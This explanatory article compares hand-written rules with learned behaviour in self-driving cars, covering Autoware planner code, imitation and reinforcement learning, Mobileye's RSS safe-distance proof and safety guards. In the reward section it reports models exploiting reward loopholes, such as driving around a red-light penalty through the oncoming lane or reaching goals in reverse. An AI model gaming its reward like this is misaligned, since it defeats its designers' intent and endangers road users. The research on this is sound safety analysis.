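# Explicit rules and learned behaviour in self-driving cars

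## How a self-driving car chooses what to do, and where rules can enter

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. Developers can control how the car behaves in two broad ways. They can write explicit rules, such as a minimum following distance or a requirement to stop at a line, which people can read, test and change one at a time. They can also train a neural network on driving data, or on scores for simulated driving, and shape its behaviour by choosing the data and the scores. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether written rules can control a car on real roads, and about whether training alone can. They also disagree about how to impose ethical constraints, such as a limit on how much danger a car may put a cyclist in to save its passenger time. Most current systems combine rules and training, so a rule's effect depends heavily on where in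 the system it applies and what the car has to learn before it can apply.

### A stop sign and a parked van

A car approaches a stop sign at a crossroads where a parked van hides the road to the left. A careful human driver stops at the line, edges forward until the road comes into view, and then either goes or waits.

Classical driving software handles this scene in a chain of steps, described in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). Cameras, radar and laser scanners supply raw measurements, and the software locates the car on a detailed map. Perception, which turns sensor data into objects, signs, lanes and signals, has to detect the stop sign and the van. Prediction forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds, but it can't do this for a car behind the van that isn't being tracked yet. The planner then chooses a trajectory, which is the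 self-driving car's path for the next few seconds and its speed at each point. Control turns the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

Autoware, an open-source driving system, handles almost exactly this scene with hand-written planner code. According to *Intersection*, a page of the Autoware Foundation's documentation, the code first marks the lanes whose traffic could cross the car's path and lays them over a grid of the surroundings. If cells in those lanes have unknown contents and are too close to the car's path, the code treats the view as blocked. The car then stops briefly at the line, stops again where its nose would first touch those lanes, and creeps forward at a set speed until the view clears or it has gone a set maximum distance.

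If another vehicle appears, the code calculates when the car would occupy the junction, adds a margin before and after, and stops the car if the other vehicle's predicted path overlaps the car's within that time. A single bad reading stops the car, which moves again only after an unbroken run of good ones. The creep speed, the margins and the maximum distance are named settings that an engineer can edit. The code's limits are just as easy to find. It runs only on lanes that the map labels with a turn direction, and it stops checking for hidden or oncoming traffic once the creeping car has passed the maximum distance, because the car is already inside the junction.

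### Modular software and end-to-end models

Software built as a chain like this is modular. If the car fails to stop, engineers can check each link to find out whether perception missed the sign or the planner mishandled it. *Comparing Output Modalities in End-to-End Driving* (Aidla, 2022) presents this as the design's attraction. The paper gives expense as the drawback, since after many years of work modular cars could still drive themselves only in areas mapped beforehand.

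The connections between modules are also a problem. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that a perception module may do well on a detection score that has little to do with good planning, and that its output can leave out information the sensors had. For example, the wheels of an approaching car might show under a van for half a second. If perception passes on only boxes around whole vehicles, the planner won't receive that information.

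An end-to-end model is a neural network that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a trajectory or control commands. Many influential recent models, as Guan and colleagues note, keep recognisable internal parts for detection, mapping and prediction, which are trained together to improve the plan. The common picture of one undivided box is roughly right for early systems. A modular car may well use trained networks for perception, and its written rules are mostly in the planner. Choosing between modular and end-to-end is therefore separate from choosing between written rules and learned behaviour, though people tend to argue about the two choices as one.

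### Two ways to train a driver

Imitation learning trains a model to copy recorded driving. In its simplest form, which Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, write out, training makes this number as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here π is the model and θ its adjustable weights, sᵢ is one of N recorded situations, aᵢ is what the human driver did in it, π(sᵢ) is what the model would do, and ℓ measures the difference between those two actions. The formula has no term for collisions or traffic law, so if most of the recorded drivers rolled through stop signs at walking pace, the model gets the best score by doing the same.

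Another weakness of copying is that the recordings hold few examples of returning to a good line, because human drivers rarely stray from one. When the model drives by itself, according to Aidla, the car drifts a little, reaches positions that were not in the training data, makes further mistakes there, and in the worst case turns off the road.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ilievski, Sedwards and colleagues (2019), in *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving*, describe the aim as the largest expected long-term reward. As a formula, training makes this number as large as possible:

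J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

Here rₜ is the reward at moment t, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less, and E is the average over all the drives that might happen. Most of this training runs in simulators, because a model needs far more practice, including crashes, than anyone could allow on a road.

What the car learns to do depends on the reward, r. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a very simple one: plus one for reaching the destination, minus one for a collision or for leaving the road, and zero otherwise. They warn that a model trained this way may well learn to reach its destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, since the reward does not penalise either. They therefore added a penalty for deviating from a second model, which had learned to imitate 30 minutes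 of human driving. In simulated traffic that replayed recorded human trips, this reduced the rate of collisions that were the model's own fault from 2.1% to 0.7%. The replayed cars could not react to anything, so this is weak evidence about how the model would interact with other drivers at a real junction, but it does suggest that a small amount of imitation can make a large difference.

Nebot and Berrio Perez write that companies usually train driving systems with imitation learning first, to get ordinary driving right, and then with reinforcement learning on rare and dangerous cases.

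### Where a written rule can enter

Suppose a team wants its car to make a full three-second stop at every stop sign. The team could put that requirement in any of seven places, and how it would change the requirement later depends on the place it chose.

The most direct place to put a rule is the planner's code. The Autoware Foundation's *Stop Line* describes Autoware code that gets the stop line from the map, sets the planned speed beyond it to zero, and lifts that limit once the car has stood still for a required number of seconds. Changing that number changes how the car behaves on its next drive, with no retraining. But the change applies everywhere, including in situations nobody considered. Stanford's team ran into this problem at the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The team had lowered the distances its car, Junior,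 needed for merging because Junior had been too cautious in qualifying. In the race, Junior turned left so close in front of another driverless car going 20 mph that the drivers following in chase cars paused the other car. The team concluded that the new distances were too short for faster traffic.

A rule can also be a penalty or a constraint on the trajectories that a planner compares. Junior's route planner added a time penalty to left turns across traffic, so the car sometimes made a slight detour to avoid one. A larger penalty makes the unwanted behaviour rarer, but the planner will still choose it if it saves enough time. A constraint against running a stop line excludes every trajectory that does so, however much time it would save. If a constraint is too tight, there may be no trajectory left, and the car then needs a safe fallback.

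An output check is separate software that tests a proposed trajectory against rules before the car follows it. In a related arrangement from NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software, a classical system and a learned one each propose a trajectory, and an arbitration layer evaluates them and picks one in real time. NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described it in a September 2026 talk, according to Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026). A new rule in an output check, such as a ban on rolling stops, takes effect at once. But the learned model hasn't changed and will keep proposing rolling stops, so a stricter check means more rejected plans and more reliance on the fallback.

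The team could instead delete every recording of a rolling stop from the training data. The rule may be written down in the team's instructions for selecting data, but the car has only the behaviour it learned from that data. Changing the rule means retraining the car's model, and nobody can predict exactly which situations the change will affect.

Rules can also enter through the reward used in training. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained models in a simulator built on the map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line spanned only the lane entering the junction. The researchers later inspected 110 red-light violations on a benchmark, and in about 16% of them the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. They suggest an extra penalty for driving through an intersection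 while the light is red. Adding it would require another training run, which took them 8 to 10 days, and the new penalty might have a loophole too.

A text instruction is the easiest kind of rule to change. A vision-language-action model turns images and text into driving actions, often with written reasoning, so an engineer could add a sentence about stop signs to its input. But nothing guarantees that the car's trajectory will follow the instruction, and Guan and colleagues list the link between language and action among the field's open problems. Alpamayo 2 Super, a vision-language-action model, produces a written trace of its reasoning along with each trajectory. The trace can mention a stop sign even when the trajectory runs it, but NVIDIA recommends using the trace to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action.

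The last place a rule can enter is outside the car, in the test that a version must pass before release or in the law. Changing either may change which cars pass, but it doesn't change how they drive until engineers respond in one of the other places. In the Tartu study, about 84% of those red-light violations happened as the light changed, after the car had already crossed the line. The researchers attributed these to a mismatch of definitions. Their reward penalised touching the line on red, while the benchmark, run in the simulator CARLA, also penalised a car that was over the line but not yet fully in the intersection when the light turned red.

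### Can people state it, can the car recognise it, will the car obey it

People who argue about rules in self-driving cars tend to conflate three questions: whether humans can state the rule, whether the car can detect that the rule applies, and whether the car will then follow it.

A rule to stop at a line for three seconds is easy to state, but a rule for giving way is much harder. Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a line. Their red-light loophole also came from an incompletely stated rule. The penalty they wrote left out the oncoming lane, which let the model avoid it.

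*Situational reasoning for road driving in an urban environment*, a paper on Caltech's entry in the Urban Challenge, notes that a car must recognise its situation before it can impose the correct traffic rule. Autoware's stop code relies on the map, so a new stop sign that is missing from the map will not trigger it. Junior had good code for waiting its turn, but it once started to pull alongside a car waiting at a stop sign because its software had not registered that car as being in the lane.

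When planner code sets the speed to zero, little besides imprecise brakes can keep the car from obeying. Whether a learned model will obey a rule is an open question. Sisask and colleagues gave their model the position of every stop line as an input and set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line in front of it. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the lines from the model changed its yielding in only one of the 63. The researchers had deliberately left stop lines out of the reward because their map did not separate stop signs from yield signs, so the model had not been trained to obey the lines. Still, the result shows that a model can receive a line's exact position and drive as though the line were not there.

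The answers also differ in strength. For hand-written code, engineers can sometimes guarantee that a behaviour will or will not occur, given stated assumptions. Ilievski and colleagues argue this about programmed logic, and describe learned logic as better at generalising but harder for people to interpret. For a learned model, engineers often have only a measured rate, which is evidence of how the model will behave but not a guarantee.

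### No list of rules, no data set

People who distrust written rules argue that no list of them can cover every driving situation. Nebot and Berrio Perez call the range of possible situations effectively unbounded, and say that engineers may spend years adding special cases for things human drivers handle intuitively. Rules also need exceptions, and the exceptions need limits. For example, a ban on crossing the centre line needs an exception for when a broken-down lorry blocks the lane. Junior's programmers went further and had the car switch to a mode that ignored traffic rules if it made no progress for long enough.

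The opposing claim is that no data set can cover every driving situation either. Nebot and Berrio Perez are enthusiastic about learned driving, but they concede most of this for imitation learning, noting that rare cases are sparse or absent in the recordings and that human drivers respond to them inconsistently. Simulation can supply extra rare cases for reinforcement learning, but it helps only as far as the simulator is realistic and the reward is right, and both are hard to achieve.

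Both claims about coverage seem correct, but neither settles much. A rule for stop signs is useful even if nobody has written one for a mattress on the motorway, and a trained model can handle junctions that were not in its training data. It is harder to tell whether a partial set of rules still constrains a car whose other behaviour is learned.

### From ALVINN to today's systems

In 1988 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a converted Chevrolet van. His paper *ALVINN* describes its inputs as a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a coarser laser range image. These fed 29 hidden units and then 45 outputs, each standing for a direction of travel from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, and it then drove 400 metres along a wooded path at half a metre per second.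 A rival group at the university had reached similar accuracy at twice that speed with conventional image processing, but those methods had taken many months to tune, while training ALVINN took half an hour once the picture generator existed.

Pomerleau concluded that "the data, not the programmer" determined which features of the image mattered. He also foresaw that the network would need examples of recovering from mistakes as well as of good driving, and that at a fork it might output two very different directions and waver between them. Two years later, Pomerleau (1990) reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network could learn in under five minutes from watching a human driver, and drive at up to 20 mph.

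Aidla describes the cars in the DARPA races, by contrast, as handcrafted, with no learned driving. In 2004 no car got further than 8 miles into a 150-mile desert course. Five finished the following year, and the Urban Challenge of 2007 added junctions and other traffic. Junior, which came second in 2007, switched between 13 hand-written states, including one for waiting at stop signs and one for letting through cars that moved out of turn, but it could not handle traffic lights.

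Faster graphics processors and larger data sets brought neural networks back. In 2016 NVIDIA's PilotNet steered a real car from camera images, much as ALVINN had. Researchers soon added a route command as an input to tell the network which way to go at a fork. Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a network trained on human driving in 2024, and Waymo now pairs a learned driver with a separate safety check. The London company Wayve has raised $2.8 billion and is pitching a learned system to carmakers, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026).

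Written rules are still in use. Ilievski and colleagues guessed in 2019 that the best planners would be hybrids in which programmed logic supervises learned modules. NVIDIA now sells something close to that, a safety-certified perception and planning system that runs beside an end-to-end one.

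## Mobileye's safe-distance rules and their proof of safety

The best-known written driving rule with a mathematical proof comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) named the rule Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It specifies how much room a car must keep around it and what the car must do when there is too little. RSS doesn't plan the drive, so it can supervise any planner, whether hand-written or learned.

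Mobileye's researchers wanted a proof of safety because they thought test driving could never provide enough evidence. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the researchers wanted a self-driving car to have only one per billion. A billion hours at 30 mph is 30 billion miles, and a company would have to drive roughly that far to support the claim, then start again whenever it changed the planning code. Even a long test can miss a fault. The researchers calculated that a car that averages one accident every N hours has at least a 13% chance of driving N hours without one, and the true figure is nearer 37%. They also rejected simulation, because a simulator that predicts one version's accidents well may not model unusual new behaviour in the next version.

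### Five rules and a definition of danger

RSS starts from the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. The authors reduce it to five rules for drivers:

- Don't hit anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
- Be careful where you can't see far.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

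Nobody could program a car with these as they stand. RSS makes them precise by defining when two road users are too close.

A situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, given the worst that either might reasonably do next. Two cars side by side on a motorway are always too close lengthwise, but the situation becomes dangerous only if one drifts towards the other.

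The "proper response" a car must then make depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. If a car was following another and the gap shrank, the follower has to brake. If the cars were side by side and one moved across, it has to stop moving across. During a short response time, a car may accelerate up to a set limit, but after that it must brake at a set minimum rate or harder until the distance is safe again. A car that has stopped in a dangerous situation must not start. If the other driver doesn't respond properly, the car must also swerve or brake harder when that would prevent the crash without endangering anyone else.

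At junctions, RSS's rules depend on which car has priority. A car on a side road is at a safe distance from main-road traffic if it can still stop before entering the junction. A car with a green light has priority, but it must brake if another car is stuck in the junction and there is room to brake.

The software works out these requirements for one other road user at a time, gets a limit on the car's acceleration from each, and obeys the strictest. This takes little computation, but it also restricts which rules RSS can contain. For example, RSS leaves out a rule that a car should speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, because it could conflict with the need to brake for the car in front.

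### The minimum following distance

The central formula gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one it is following. It covers the worst case, in which the leader brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can. The follower accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at only the minimum rate the rule requires.

Let v be the follower's speed, w the leader's speed, ρ the response time, a the follower's maximum acceleration, b its minimum braking and B the leader's maximum braking. The follower covers vρ + ½aρ² before it starts to brake, and by then its speed is v + aρ. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed s travels s²/(2b) before it stops. The leader travels w²/(2B) while stopping, and the follower can use that stretch of road too. The gap therefore has to be at least:

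d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 1 second, the follower's maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², its minimum braking is 4 m/s² and the leader's maximum braking is 8 m/s². The follower covers 20 + 1 = 21 m before braking, reaches 22 m/s and then needs another 60.5 m to stop. The leader stops in 25 m. The required gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m, or about 2.8 seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

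| Change to the example | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Follower's minimum braking is 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m |
| Response time is 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 40.4 m |
| Leader's maximum braking is 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 61.5 m |
| Leader could stop instantly | 81.5 m |

Every row uses the same speeds and formula, but the required gap ranges from 36 to 82 m. Whoever chooses the other values therefore decides much of how the car drives.

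For two cars heading towards each other, the safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances. The rules require the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder than the car on the correct side.

### How the proof works

The proof first covers a single dangerous episode, which begins when the gap has shrunk to exactly d. If the follower is slower than the leader then, the gap grows until their speeds match. From then on the leader is always the slower car, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and the formula guarantees that the follower stops before it reaches the leader. This step requires b to be smaller than B. If the follower braked harder than the leader, the cars could touch while both were still moving, even though their stopping points were far enough apart.

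The second part, an induction, extends this to a whole drive. A car may not start in a dangerous situation, so the drive begins safely. If a safe situation never becomes dangerous, there is no collision, because two cars can't collide without first getting too close. If it does, the proper response keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped, and a stopped follower has to wait until it is safe to start. Either way, the car reaches its next safe moment without a collision, and the same argument applies from there.

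Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to multiple lanes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. They conclude that no collisions can occur if everyone on the road follows the rules, a result they call "utopia". The guarantee for a single car is more useful in practice. A car that responds properly will never hit the car it is following, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than B.

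In the worked example, if the leader brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 5 m less, and a follower that does no more than the rule requires will hit it. If the follower can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road, it needs a gap of 76.7 m but has left only 56.5 m. According to the paper, the numbers can vary with road conditions, but the software then has to know that the road is wet.

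### What the proof leaves out

RSS is designed so that the car never causes an accident and makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes. It does not guarantee that the car will never crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the drivers around it from hitting it. "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" says that avoiding such situations would mean staying in the car park.

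A crash can even happen without anyone being clearly responsible. Suppose a car is following another at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The follower was allowed to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. If another car is alongside, the follower may be unable to avoid the stationary vehicle. The driver who swerved broke the rules but wasn't in the crash.

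The largest gap in the proof is perception. The formulas take the positions and speeds of other road users as given, but a car can't keep its distance from a cyclist it hasn't detected. For perception errors, Mobileye offers a limit on their probability. It proposes three separate sensing systems, with a majority decision on whether the situation is dangerous. If each system has a probability of at most p of missing a real danger, and at most p of reporting a false one, the combined system makes one of these errors with probability at most 6cp². The number c reflects how often two systems fail together, and it is 1 if their errors are independent.

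With p at 1 in 100,000 and c at 1, the result is 6 in 10 billion, which is within Mobileye's target of one in a billion per hour. If c is 10, the result rises to 6 in a billion and misses the target. Mobileye argues that cameras and radar fail for different reasons, and that cameras and laser scanners make different kinds of mistake in bad weather. This is plausible, but only measurement could confirm it. The overall safety claim for the car is therefore a measured rate, even though part of it rests on a proof.

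### RSS as a check on other planners

Developers seldom build RSS into the planner itself. According to *Safe and Personalizable Logical Guidance for Trajectory Planning of Autonomous Driving* (2024), that is hard to do, and many developers use RSS only as an extra validation step. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which any planner can drive while a monitor checks the safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the monitor hands control to a simple controller that carries out the proper response, and it hands control back once the distance is safe by some margin. This suits learned planners, because engineers only have to prove things about the distance and the simple controller, not about the network. Researchers have also used RSS in reinforcement learning to block unsafe actions during both training and testing, according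 to work cited in *eRSS-RAMP* (2024).

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, tested a check of this kind on TransFuser v6, an end-to-end driving model trained by imitation learning. They left the model unchanged and placed a guard between its commands and the car. The guard's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule limits either the throttle and brake or the steering. If the model's command breaks a limit, the guard substitutes the nearest command that satisfies every limit.

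Adding the guard to the model raised its success rate by 15% on Fail2Drive, a set of rare driving situations, and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. These were closed-loop tests, in which the planner's choices change what happens next. The benchmark's overall driving score did not change, so the guard doesn't seem to have made the car much worse at getting around.

This is good evidence that a few written rules can help a learned driver without retraining. It is weaker evidence for RSS, because only the obstacle rule uses an RSS-style distance, and its version of the distance leaves out the follower's acceleration during the response time. In the worked example, it would require 45 m instead of 56.5 m. The guard also gets most of its information from the model it is checking, including the planned path and the camera detections. It uses radar data directly, which helps with objects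 that the model can't classify. When the model plans a path around an obstacle, the guard checks a narrower strip of road to avoid blocking the manoeuvre. That makes sense for a double-parked van, but it means the model's plan can make the guard's check less strict.

An earlier simulation, in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compared RSS with a safeguard that had learned when to brake. Each handled emergency braking for a car driven by a standard hand-written car-following formula. In deliberately dangerous traffic, the car had 8.5 collisions per 1,000 km with RSS and 7.5 with the learned safeguard. It also braked hard more often with RSS, 92.6 times per 1,000 km compared with 58.3. After the researchers adjusted the results to represent normal traffic, the collision rates were 8.0 per million km with RSS and 4.8 with the learned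 safeguard.

The researchers attribute most of the difference to the fact that the learned safeguard took cars behind into account. Under RSS, a driver who hits the car in front is normally responsible, so a car can brake hard, get hit from behind and still have followed every rule.

### Too cautious, or not cautious enough

Critics often say that RSS makes a car drive too cautiously. With the numbers in the worked example, a car travelling at 30 m/s, a motorway speed, needs a gap of about 103 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves note that drivers at that speed commonly keep much less than 45 m. Other drivers would keep moving into the larger gap, and the car would have to brake each time.

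Mobileye proposes a shorter response time and higher minimum braking, because a computer reacts faster than a person and can brake more effectively. Halving the response time and raising the minimum braking to 6 m/s² reduces the required gap at 30 m/s to about 39 m, which is close to ordinary driving. But the car then has to brake at 6 m/s² whenever someone cuts in too close, which is unpleasant for passengers and risky for anyone close behind.

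Mobileye has also proposed a variant of RSS for cars with human drivers. *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that mild interventions could prevent crashes without slowing traffic. It estimates, based on what existing sensors can detect, that the variant would prevent roughly 99% of front-to-rear crashes. Another option is to vary how cautious the check is. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) reports early experiments on one-tenth-scale race cars with a safety filter that became stricter when the learned driver was less confident. In familiar conditions the cars lapped as fast as they did with the most permissive fixed filter, and in unfamiliar conditions they were as safe as with the strictest. The idea may well carry over to RSS, but the strictness of a written rule would then depend on a learned model's confidence.

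People also criticise RSS for not being cautious enough, especially about hidden pedestrians. RSS lets a car assume that hidden road users stay within certain speed limits. Without that assumption, a car could never pull out past a building at a junction, because something behind the building could always be coming fast enough to hit it. The 2017 paper applies this to a child behind a parked car, and says the car may assume that a hidden pedestrian won't cut into its path.

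The rule for visible pedestrians involves a similar trade-off. When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and a car approaches on green, the car may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If they step out too late for the car to stop and it hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) argues that the main purpose of RSS is to rule out the car's responsibility, and that RSS doesn't show that the remaining risk is reasonable. I think this is the most serious objection to RSS, because a car could satisfy every formula and still pass parked vans, which might hide a child, faster than most parents would accept.

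Mobileye's *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* rejects the charge that RSS is about avoiding blame. It says that human judgment includes avoiding accidents as well as blame, and that right of way never entitles the car to cause a collision. The car may break a traffic law to avoid a collision, for example by crossing a solid line, but it may not cause one accident to avoid another, even if the one it causes looks less severe. Read literally, this rule would stop a car from swerving into an empty parked car to avoid hitting a pedestrian, though many people would think it should swerve.

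Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety Unwritten Rules of the Road* describes a driver who has the right of way but slows down anyway, and so avoids a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. An RSS car would do the same only if its engineers had assumed that hidden pedestrians can move fast enough to make slowing necessary. More recently, *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) added a broader requirement. A self-driving system should fail no more often than human drivers do, and it should also eliminate unreasonable risk, with the company disclosing which risks it considers unreasonable. This addresses the criticism more directly, but the company still makes that decision itself.

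Two other objections concern how RSS assigns responsibility. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS could wrongly assign responsibility to drivers who help someone by departing from the proper response. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), researchers searched a simulator for crashes and found one in which a pedestrian walked into the front corner of a car after behaviour that RSS classed as proper at every step. The crash shows that one party's compliance may not be enough, but it doesn't refute the proof, which requires both parties to respond properly. The researchers also used only some of the rules.

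### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued from the start that regulators should set the parameters, because those numbers determine what every driver may assume about everyone else. Mobileye has since said that regulators should also decide how often a self-driving car may fail.

IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, took on part of this job in 2022 with its standard IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must consider when they build a safety model. The working group asked whether a car should allow for others jumping sideways into the road at any moment, or rely on experience of what people usually do. A 2025 amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user.

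The standard specifies which assumptions developers should make but lets them choose the values. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) offers methods for choosing and validating those values. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard even if one's car keeps 36 m from the car ahead and the other's keeps 56 m. A regulator or court can still use the standard as a list of numbers to request, though a purely learned planner may not have those numbers.

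### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

NVIDIA developed a similar system, the Safety Force Field. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) make nearly the same conditional promise as Mobileye. They accept that a car cannot guarantee safety, because safety also depends on what others do, but say it can guarantee not to contribute to an unsafe situation. If everyone did the same, there would be no collisions.

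NVIDIA's Safety Force Field uses a different method from Mobileye's rules. It assumes that every nearby road user carries out a "safety procedure" and predicts whether they would collide. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface* says the default procedure is to hold the steering angle and stop, but engineers can choose to have cars straighten up while they stop. Ng's *Eliminating Collisions with Safety Force Field* describes the software as an independent supervisor that checks the main planner's controls in real time and can veto and correct them. It can also supervise a human driver.

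NVIDIA describes the Safety Force Field as based purely on avoiding obstacles, whereas RSS also has rules about who has priority. It therefore needs less information about the road, but it can't tell a car that is waiting its turn from one that is about to go. It also doesn't resolve the problem of hidden pedestrians. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* notes that NVIDIA's researchers did not publish the assumptions they built in.

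### What Mobileye says about end-to-end learning

Mobileye uses learned models throughout its software but doesn't want a single model to do everything. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes a mixture of end-to-end learning and separate modules, in which RSS supplies safety principles that "don't need to be learned". In an investor presentation, Mobileye also classes Waymo's approach as compound, and Tesla's as end-to-end. Mobileye has not yet shown how its approach performs at scale without a driver. In July 2026, CTech reported that Mobileye's first commercial robotaxi service, with Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA, was due to begin by the end of the year.

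*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), published in May 2026, is Mobileye's fullest argument against relying on data alone. It starts from the finding that the error of large neural networks falls very slowly as training data grows, roughly in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1. At that rate, cutting the error from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million would take about 10⁴⁰ times as much data and an equally enormous model.

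*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, a companion post by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), explains why this might happen. Ordinary scenes often have several acceptable answers, such as changing lanes or staying put, but the recording shows only one. This makes the training updates from those scenes noisy, and the noise drowns out what the model could learn from rare scenes. In their mathematical model, a scene that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as much training to learn.

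This is a plausible account of why rare cases are hard, but it doesn't show that end-to-end driving will fail. The proof covers a small network with one hidden layer, the exponent of 0.1 comes from language models, and Mobileye sells the alternative. The paper says that end-to-end learning can work, and that the problem is relying simply on collecting more data.

They also object to judging a model by its average error. Suppose a model fails whenever a motorcyclist has fallen and is lying in the road facing traffic. This happens so rarely that it barely affects the average. Mobileye uses an AI agent called Meteor to look for failures like this. Meteor describes each one in words, finds or generates many variations, and checks that the model keeps failing on them. The company then trains the model on those examples.

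Meteor might propose, for example, that a model tends to overlook pedestrians whose legs or heads are hidden. Mobileye has to fix that with more training, because RSS can keep a car away only from pedestrians that the perception system has detected.

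## Traffic law written as ranked rules and logic

RSS covers how far a car stays from other road users and who goes first. Traffic law contains many more rules, and they sometimes conflict. For example, a driver may have to cross a solid line to leave room for a cyclist. Several research groups have tried to write larger parts of the law as explicit rules, and one has used such rules to choose a car's manoeuvres on public roads.

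### The Waterloo rule engine

*A Rule-Based Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Bouchard, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2024) describes a planner, built at the University of Waterloo in Canada, that chooses every manoeuvre with if-then rules. Other software then works out a smooth trajectory for that manoeuvre.

The rules form two layers. The manoeuvre layer checks the scene against all its rules at once and lists every manoeuvre they require. The seven possible manoeuvres are ranked from most to least conservative, starting with an emergency stop and ending with holding a target speed. The engine keeps only the most conservative one on the list. The parameter layer then sets its details, such as where to stop.

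Suppose the car approaches a junction at 35 km/h, with a stop line ahead and a pedestrian on the crossing. Three rules apply. One is to drive at the speed limit, one is to stop at the end of the lane because someone is on the crossing, and one is to stop at the stop line. Stopping is more conservative than holding a speed, so the engine discards the speed rule. The parameter layer then chooses the stop line, because it uses the end of the lane only when no rule requires stopping at the stop line.

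An algorithm wrote these rules from scenes that an expert had labelled with the correct behaviour. It looked for a scene that the current rules got wrong. If no rule produced the right behaviour there, it added one that applied to every scene. Otherwise it narrowed a rule that had produced the wrong behaviour by adding a condition. It repeated this until the rules reproduced every label. From 683 scenes it produced 330 manoeuvre rules and 16 parameter rules. Of the manoeuvre rules, 111 call for an emergency stop, and 63 of those only catch malformed input from other software.

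The planner therefore learned its rules from data, but engineers can still read each rule and trace a bad decision to the scenes that led to it. To correct the decision, they label the new scene, remove irrelevant details and run the algorithm again. Even rules that reproduce all 683 labels may be wrong about a scene that isn't among them.

Bouchard and colleagues tested the car over 110 km of busy urban roads, including 324 junctions and 84 left turns across traffic. It passed parked vehicles by moving partly into the oncoming lane. The safety driver took control 58 times, about once every 1.9 km. They put this at about 98% autonomy, similar to NVIDIA's PilotNet, but the formula counts each takeover as only six seconds of human driving. They acknowledge that the two cars had different tasks.

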